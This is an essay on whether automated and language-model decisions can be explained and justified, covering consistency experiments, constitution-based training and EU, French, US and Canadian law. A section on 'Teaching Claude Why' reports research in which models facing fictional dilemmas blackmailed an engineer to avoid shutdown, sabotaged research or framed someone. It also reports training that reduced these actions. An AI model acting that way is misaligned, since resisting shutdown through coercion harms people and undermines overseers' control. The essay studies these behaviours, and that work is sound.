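*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) takes up the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that a reason is typically broader than the decision it supports. If the office refuses a claim because the income exceeds 1,100, it commits itself to refusing similar claims with higher incomes. One can therefore test the reason on other cases without knowing what happened inside the model.

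Some language models make decisions that conflict with the principles they state. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of immigration decisions, models wrote that gender should not influence the outcome, but they slightly favoured female candidates when they had to choose between applicants.

Other results are more encouraging. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and disregarded sympathy, which was legally irrelevant. Law students had done the same, but sympathy had influenced the judges.

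In this case, GPT-4o applied the legal standard more consistently than the professionals. But the experiment varied only two features of a single dispute. A model's decisions could be unaffected by how sympathetic a defendant is and still depend on a detail the experiment didn't vary, such as the order of the arguments.

The easiest way to construct a matched case is to repeat the same case. Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and have measured how often the verdict changes on repeated runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two models each compared 80 pairs of answers, ten times per pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times for 92.5 percent of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 82 percent, or 76 percent when the two answers were in the opposite order.

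The instability is concentrated in certain questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, hardly ever changed on three knowledge questions, but the flip rate on three coding questions was between 28 and 46 percent.

An operator could run the model several times and take the majority verdict. If a single run differs from the model's usual verdict 20 percent of the time, the majority of five independent runs differs from it only about 6 percent of the time. If the single-run rate is 46 percent, the majority still differs about 43 percent of the time. Repetition helps least when the model's verdicts are almost evenly split, and it does not remove a consistent preference for whichever side comes first.

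*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested language models on 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which at least one judge had dissented. Some models wrote arguments for each side, and others decided the cases after reading the facts and arguments. Across eight judge models, reversing the order of the parties changed the outcome in 11.2 to 57.8 percent of trials.

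For comparison, a judge who tossed a coin would change the outcome in half of the trials, and one who always sided with the first party would change it in all of them. The cases were deliberately hard, so these rates would probably be lower for routine claims. But no legal principle a model cites in its ruling justifies favoring the party who comes first.

### Reasons for either outcome

Competent judges had disagreed in each of these 15 appeals, so each side presumably had a respectable argument. A model that can write both arguments is doing what lawyers routinely do. Suttle and Lillis point out that a good judge must also be open to persuasion, because hearing both parties would otherwise be pointless, but must not decide the case on the advocates' skill.

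Reasons written by a language model become a problem when an institution offers them as evidence that its decision was right. Suppose that 80 of an office's 100 refusals are correct, and that the model can write a convincing letter for 95 percent of the correct refusals and 90 percent of the wrong ones. That makes 76 convincing letters for correct refusals and 18 for wrong ones. A reader of a convincing letter can then be 81 percent sure that the refusal was correct, up from 80 percent before reading it.

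The letter would be better evidence if the model could write a convincing one for only 10 percent of the wrong refusals. Only two wrong refusals would then have convincing letters, and a convincing letter would raise the probability that the refusal was right to about 97 percent. An office can make wrong refusals harder to defend by requiring letters to cite a specific rule and a fact that the claimant can check. If the income limit is 1,100 and the claimant earns 1,000, the model cannot truthfully write that her income is too high. A letter that appeals to "all the circumstances" could support either decision, as Claude Sonnet 4's two accounts of the same debt did.

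Ordinary prose can support either outcome of a decision, unlike a derivation from a fixed set of voting axioms. To test how well reviewers can tell right decisions from wrong ones by reading a model's letters, an office could have the model write a letter for each outcome in old cases with known errors, then ask reviewers which letter is sound. If the reviewers do no better than chance, the letters are not evidence that the decisions are right.

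Human officials can also write good reasons for bad decisions, but Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that the duty to give reasons works partly by restraining the person who decides. Someone who expects to defend a decision takes more care, and may change it if they cannot think of a good defence. Reasons also make a decision more acceptable and so strengthen the authority of whoever made it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear that machine-written explanations will make decisions more acceptable without restraining the people who make them.

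This fear is well founded when a model writes the letter after another system has decided, since the letter cannot affect the decision. It is less clearly founded when the model that decides writes out its reasoning first. Lanham and colleagues found that the answer sometimes depends on that text, and when it does, the writing could restrain the decision to some degree.

### Training on written principles

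Besides training a model on people's preferences, developers can train it on principles to try to make its decisions follow from those principles. Anthropic trains its models using *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from them. The document warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested what such training achieves. In earlier research at Anthropic, some models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples, then measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table shows the average over these tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

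| Added training examples | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant avoided the harmful action in every example behind the second and third rows. The two sets of examples differed in the text around the action, which more often discussed the model's values in the third row. Learning from right actions alone had only a small effect, much as networks trained on correct election winners did not reliably learn the axioms behind them.

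In the advice examples, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. These examples are the stronger evidence that the model learned something general, because they did not resemble the tests. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests can be misleading, because it can lower the test score without making the model much safer elsewhere.

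It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference, because the instructions added to generate the better examples may also have improved the responses in other ways. For the advice examples, a model also rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, harmful actions rose to 19 percent, so advice examples alone are not enough. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal, and the reasoning was one part of that quality.

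In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. Although the stories were not about blackmail, the model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly used small and medium-sized models and do not fully understand why the documents work. They add that the dilemma tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, although Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with these methods, scored zero on them.

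Seven months later, Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, was less hopeful, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, because Lindsey is describing only what often happens.

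### Reciting a principle and following it

A model trained on a document might learn to recite it without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this by comparing models trained on different amounts and mixtures of constitutional documents. Those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and chose blackmail less often. The researchers conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalised the content.

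Other results suggest that the principles were tied partly to the name Claude. The trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". In one of the fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude, although a principle against sabotage would apply whatever the AI's name.

A single document also leaves room for different behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 conversations to measure how the values in Claude's responses vary across models and languages. The company writes that no document can anticipate every value that might come up, and that it aims for good judgement instead. Some variation may be appropriate, since people in different places ask for different things. But a welfare claimant should not get a different decision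 because she applied in another language.

An office that gives a model a written rule can test whether the model's decisions follow from it by changing the rule. Suppose the rule sets an income limit of 1,100, and the office has 1,000 old claims. In 60 of them, the income is between 1,100 and 1,300 and the claimant meets every other condition. If the office raises the limit to 1,300 and runs the model again, it should grant those 60 claims and change no other decision. If it grants only 40 and changes 15 other decisions, the limit influences the model's decisions but does not determine them, even if the letters cite the correct limit in every case.

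### Checking a letter on its merits

The letters can still be useful, because a normative reason can justify a decision without having caused it. Babic and colleagues give the example of a judge who must decide whether the "navigable waters" in an American statute include wetlands. The drafters' intent and any general connection between wetlands and rivers are equally relevant to the answer whether or not the judge wants to protect wetlands.

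An official can treat a model's letter like that judge's opinion. She can check that the limit is 1,100, that the claimant earns 1,400 and that no exception applies. If all three are true, the rule requires refusal, whatever produced the letter. Babic and colleagues think justifications should generally not be automated. When an official makes these checks before signing the letter, the model has only drafted the reason, and she takes responsibility for it.

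The check covers only the claim in front of her. Babic and colleagues note that people want to know one another's motives in order to decide whom to trust in future. Similarly, an office that plans to use the model again needs to know how it will decide the next claim. The office can't learn this from a sound letter about the current claim, because a model that responds to the claimant's religion could have written the same letter. To find out, the office has to change details in the files and run the model again.

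Comparing a model's reasons across decisions matters most where the rule leaves room for judgement. An official who read Claude Sonnet 4's rejection letter could reasonably accept that the debt was too high, and a colleague who read the approval letter could reasonably accept that good credit outweighed the debt. The rejected applicant would have grounds for complaint only if someone compared the two letters. In ordinary use there is no approval letter, and only people who can run the model on an altered version of the file can produce one.

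## What law and public institutions require

A welfare claimant usually cannot run the office's model on an altered copy of her file, so what she can learn depends largely on what the law requires the office to tell her. Recent laws on automated decisions mostly require explanations. Duties to justify a decision tend to be older and come from administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers.

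### A refused phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

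The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding on its own, and legal scholars argued for years about whether the regulation contained a right to one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good and so could not explain the refusal.

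In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had already rejected the argument that a credit agency only supplies scores and the company using them makes the decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* summarises the ruling: producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract. If only the phone company's decision counted, the phone company would owe CK information that only the agency had.

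In CK's case, the court held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Sending them a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. An organisation has to explain its system even if the system is complex. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

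The words "actually applied" require the stated reasons to be faithful, so a fluent letter that names the wrong factors would not comply. But the agency does not have to defend the factors it used. CK might learn that her address lowered her score without learning why an address should count against anyone. The court wrote that people need to understand "the reasons which led to that decision" to contest it, and these are explanatory reasons. To argue that the decision was wrong, CK would need a standard from another source, such as discrimination law.

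Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the list would replace what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

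### When an official takes part in the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so an office may try to avoid it by having an official sign each refusal. Article 86 of the EU AI Act has no such limit. It applies when the "deployer", or user, of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III bases a decision on the system's output. The list includes systems for deciding on public benefits, credit, jobs and education. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

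On a generous reading, the "main elements" of a decision that must be explained under Article 86 of the EU AI Act include the legal ground for a refusal. Even then, the deployer would have to state the ground but not defend it. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation, so it mostly supplements the GDPR.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

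It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among those postponed until December 2027, so an office could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk before then. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which is already part of the Act. The amendments do not settle which reading is correct.

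Public offices may have even longer to comply. If a high-risk system was in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act generally covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare office that keeps an old model unchanged could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until then.

An office can also dispute that its system is high-risk. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change the classification. But a provider can exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and the provider makes that assessment itself.

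### Self-learning algorithms in French administration

France restricts which systems a public body may rely on at all. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council reviewed a law that allowed administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm. The Council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, pointing to these safeguards:

- The office must say that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the main features of how it applied the algorithm.
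- If it cannot do so without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal, and the office may not then decide the appeal by algorithm alone.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

The Council added that the office must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, clearly and in detail, how the algorithm processed their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the office's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision about an individual.

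This does not ban every learned system. A welfare office could train a network on past claims, test it, fix its parameters and approve that version. The network would then no longer revise its own rules, but the office would still have to explain in detail how the network treated each claimant. A formula with three weights could easily meet that requirement, but a network with millions of parameters might not, even with those parameters fixed.

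These duties concern explanation. A separate French rule comes closer to requiring justification, since a public body that refuses a benefit must state the considerations of law and fact it relied on. In 2020 the Council also required universities to publish, after each admissions round, the criteria they had used for first-year admissions, including any use of algorithms.

### Reasons that an American court will accept

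The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires American federal agencies to briefly state their grounds when they deny a written application, unless the grounds are obvious. After a formal hearing, an agency must also give its findings and reasons on every important issue of fact, law and discretion. Courts can set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The Supreme Court has made these duties stricter. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), it held that courts must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave, so the agency's lawyers cannot defend the decision with a better argument they think of during the lawsuit. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the Court required a rational connection between the facts an agency found and the choice it made.

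Babic and colleagues propose that people can justify a black box's output without knowing what produced it, as long as they have a sound normative reason for the outcome. Under *Chenery*, however, an agency must also have relied on that reason when it decided. An official could meet this requirement by working through the reasons before adopting a model's recommendation, but an agency could not meet it by refusing a claim automatically and looking for reasons only after the claimant sued.

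Courts rarely ask whether an official's stated reason was the real one, but the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found that this reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back, although it also held that the government could have had lawful grounds for asking the question. American law therefore sometimes requires an official's stated reason to be the real one as well as a good one, but the challengers in this case had internal documents that ordinary claimants would not get.

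In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires officials, including state officials, to offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments. The decision-maker must give reasons, identify the evidence behind them, and rely only on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing. A model's score would be hard to use under this standard unless the recipient could question it.

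### Loomis and the secret risk score

American courts have demanded less when a score forms only part of a decision. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned that COMPAS, the program discussed earlier, had rated him as likely to reoffend. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because its developer kept the method secret.

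The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016), noting that he could check the answers and records that went into his COMPAS risk score. But it held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must warn judges that the method is secret and that studies suggest the scores may be biased against minorities.

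Loomis was entitled to a justification of his sentence but not to an explanation of the score. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. If that is true, the secrecy did Loomis little harm, but the score's purpose is unclear. If the score did make the sentence longer, the other factors could still support the sentence and hide the score's effect. Nobody can tell from the judge's reasons which of these happened.

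### Canada's directive

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, requires both an explanation and a justification. It applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using a system, the department must assess its likely impact and publish the result. For systems in the two highest of four impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

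Since 2023, a department that refuses someone a benefit has had to explain in plain language what the system did, which data and criteria it used and what its output means. It must also give "a justification of the administrative decision", including the main factors behind it. The directive is an internal government policy, so someone who gets a poor explanation would normally challenge the refusal under administrative law.

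Canadian administrative law makes a similar distinction. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable". Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must use them to justify the decision to the people it affects.

| Source | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation that controls the data | The person concerned | Explanation |
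| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person affected | Explanation |
| French rules on algorithms | Public bodies | The person concerned | Explanation |
| US administrative law | Agencies | The applicant and the courts | Justification |
| *Loomis* | The sentencing judge | The defendant | Justification, without an explanation of the score |
| Canadian directive | Federal departments | The applicant, with some information for the public | Both |

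### One refused claim in the EU and Canada

Suppose a woman with three children and an income of 1,000 applies for family support. The statute grants it to families who earn less than 1,100 and cannot meet their basic costs. The office uses a model trained on past decisions and refuses anyone who scores below 0.50. She scores 0.44, but would have scored 0.56 if she had not moved house twice in the past year.

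In an EU country, a national law will probably have authorised the automated decision, and that law must contain safeguards. When she asks for the logic involved, the office replies that the model used her income, the number of her children and her recent addresses, and that she would have received support if she had not moved. If this explanation is true, it could well meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If the file wrongly records two moves instead of one, she can correct it. If the record is right, she knows which factor to challenge, but the office has not told her why moving house should count against a family.

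If an official looks at the score and signs the refusal, the office may say that the decision was not solely automated. The applicant could cite the SCHUFA ruling and argue that the official drew strongly on the score. That ruling concerned a score passed from one company to another, so a court would have to extend it to a score the office produced for itself. Article 86 would be a simpler basis for her request once it clearly applies.

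Suppose she applies to a Canadian federal department under the same statute. It tells her in advance that it uses the system. When it refuses her claim, it has to give her much the same information about her moves and also justify the refusal. The statute doesn't mention moving house, so the department might argue that people who move frequently tend to be staying with relatives who pay their costs, but it would need evidence. If it has none, a court could find the refusal unreasonable.

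The contrast is smaller in practice, because many EU countries' own administrative law requires public bodies to give reasons. The French rule on stating considerations of law and fact would expose the same gap between the statute and the model. The contrast matters more when the decision-maker is a company. CK's phone operator did not owe her the reasons that a public body would, so an accurate explanation might be all she could get.

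### Letting justification decide what to explain

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, think that the long debate about a right to explanation started from the wrong end. In their view, lawmakers should first decide who has to justify what to whom, and then ask which explanations would help. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens of a democracy should be able to hold powerful institutions to account, including companies whose decisions shape public life.
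2. An institution is accountable if it must justify its conduct to someone who can oversee and sanction it.
3. With machine learning, the choices that most need justifying come before any individual decision. They include what the system should predict, which data it learns from and which policy or commercial aim it serves.
4. Information about a single decision reveals little about those choices.
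5. Institutions should therefore justify whole systems, especially to regulators with the information, money and powers to judge them.

In the example, the claimant needs a few plain sentences about her moves. A regulator would want to know why the office trained the model on past decisions, how many of those decisions were wrong, and who set the threshold at 0.50. A technical account of the network might not help either of them.

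Article 35 of the GDPR already requires organisations to assess whether high-risk processing is necessary and proportionate before they begin. But they have no general duty to publish the assessment, so the public may never see how an organisation justified the processing. Gillis and Simons attribute several of the GDPR's limits to its origin in privacy law, which treats people as separate holders of rights and provides little democratic oversight of whole systems.

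Gillis and Simons's third and fourth steps are convincing for learned systems, where one decision is a small sample of what the model does. Their preference for regulators is less convincing. They acknowledge that oversight bodies can be undemocratic, giving central banks as an example, but set the problem aside. A regulator might also accept a justification that the people affected would reject.

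CK's case suggests that individual rights and system-wide oversight depend on each other more than Gillis and Simons acknowledge. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose its logic only after CK complained, and the mismatch became apparent because she could compare what the agency told her with the refusal. A regulator that received only summary statistics might have missed it.

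### Publishing goals and test results

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose that institutions justify their systems to the public directly. The institution would publish the system's goal, how developers turned the goal into something measurable, and how well the system achieves it. The welfare office might publish this:

| What it publishes | Example | What someone could object |
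|---|---|---|
| The goal and whom it benefits | Support families who cannot meet basic costs | The statute may set a different goal |
| How developers translated the goal | The model predicts whether past officials would have granted the claim | Past officials may have been wrong |
| Test results | In an audit of 1,000 eligible families, the model refused 60 | It refused 24 of the 200 families with four or more children, and 36 of the other 800 |

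The last row shows why explaining each decision separately is not enough. The model wrongly refused 12 percent of the large families but only 4.5 percent of the others. Each of the 24 large families wrongly refused could get an accurate letter naming its income or recent moves, and none of these letters would reveal the difference in error rates.

Loi and colleagues make a related criticism of explanations that tell people what would have changed the result, the kind that the CJEU suggested might be enough. Such explanations presuppose that the features they name are acceptable. They can also mislead. A model may discriminate by postcode without using race, so race will not appear in the explanation. The explanation will also make a model look unfair if it uses race to correct an imbalance in its errors.

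Publishing design goals also suits collective decisions. If a city used a network to choose which projects to fund, the choice would affect everyone but would not be a decision about any one person, so rights like those in Articles 15 and 86 would fit it badly. The city could still publish what it trained the network to do, how often the network violated the principles voters care about, and, if the network was certified, the proof.

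Loi and colleagues go further and argue that if an institution consistently uses a model that serves a justifiable goal well enough, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. They rely on John Rawls's account of procedural justice, in which a fair procedure can make its outcome just. The argument resembles the earlier defence of a town that adopts a voting rule for good reasons before anyone votes.

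Justifying an outcome by how it was reached works best where no correct answer exists apart from the procedure, as with a fair lottery. Rawls treated criminal trials differently, because a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Benefit claims are like trials because the statute sets the correct answer. It entitles all 1,000 families in the audit to support, so the 60 refusals are wrong even if no better model exists. The office may have been right to use the model, but it still owes those families their money.

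A family also cannot learn from a system-level justification whether it is one of the 60. Loi and colleagues intend such a justification to show the public whether the system is acceptable. An applicant still needs a way to have someone examine her own claim, and the audit figures are a good argument for giving her one.

### Secrets and gaming

The most common objection to disclosure is that it gives away trade secrets, and the legal sources treat this objection differently. In *Loomis*, the company could keep its method secret while courts kept using the scores. The French Council did not require offices to reveal protected secrets, but an office that withholds them cannot let the algorithm decide alone. In CK's case, the CJEU held that an organisation claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The court also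 ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

The CJEU's solution is sensible but slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, and the case then had to return to a court in Vienna. The phone contract in dispute was worth 10 euros a month, and few people would pursue a case that small for more than five years.

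Checking an explanation can also require other people's data. The expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to give CK a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have compared cases to see whether the agency applied the rule it described, which a single letter could not show. But the list would have revealed information about strangers. Under the CJEU's ruling, a regulator or court can examine such data and decide how much to disclose.

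Institutions also worry that people will use explanations to game the system. If the welfare office reveals that moving house lowers the score, some claimants will stop reporting their moves. The worry is weak where the criteria are sound and officials can check the facts. Anyone can already read the income limit in the statute, for example, and someone who takes a lower-paid job to get below it at least meets the condition. If claimants can improve their scores by changing something unrelated to need, the office has a reason to drop that factor as well as to hide it.

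Gaming is a more serious problem in fraud investigations. If an office says it inspects every claim with a reported income below 600, dishonest claimants will report 601. The office could keep that threshold secret and still publish the purpose of the inspections, the share that find fraud and the share that trouble innocent families. Design publicity is useful because it lets the public judge the system without learning how to evade it.

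### Formulaic reasons and the case against explainability duties

A duty to give reasons can produce standard phrases. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and its implementing regulation provides a sample form with boxes to tick, including one for "Length of residence". According to the official commentary, a lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can tick this box without saying whether the period was too short.

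A lender's notice explaining why it refused a loan can be accurate and useful for correcting errors, but it does not justify the refusal. A general duty to add a justification might only produce longer standard phrases. Canada's approach offers some protection against this if a court can ask whether the stated factors support the refusal under the statute, but usually no statute says who deserves a loan.

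Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive a right to information that they have neither the time nor the expertise to use. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues go further in *The Case Against Explainability* and argue that duties to explain automated decisions may do more harm than good. They say that giving reasons restrains officials, strengthens their authority, supports due process and shows that a human exercised judgement. They think the explanations that software generates for users strengthen authority but don't serve the other purposes well.

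The experiments described earlier support part of this, since people trusted results more when they saw reasons or information researchers had chosen to fit them. The argument is strong against a law that would accept any plausible explanation, but weaker against the CJEU's standard, because an explanation of what the agency actually applied would help CK contest the refusal, which is part of due process.

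People also still shape an office's decisions after it automates them. Someone chose to include recent addresses in the welfare model, and might have left them out if they had known that the office would have to defend this factor in every refusal letter. A duty to justify can therefore improve decisions even when no official considers the individual claim, as long as the system's designers expect to answer for it. The duty gives them no incentive to choose defensible factors if another program can satisfy it by writing letters afterwards.

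### Who has to answer

Each of these laws places the duty on people or institutions (the controller, deployer, agency, judge or department), not on the software.

A system that refuses benefits completes a task that officials have given it, as mail-sorting software does, but it also exercises public power over people who cannot go elsewhere. Existing law can deal with this as long as an office remains responsible for the refusal and a court can overturn it. If officials could no longer override the system, they could still pass on its reasons, but no official could change the decision if a claimant showed that those reasons were bad.
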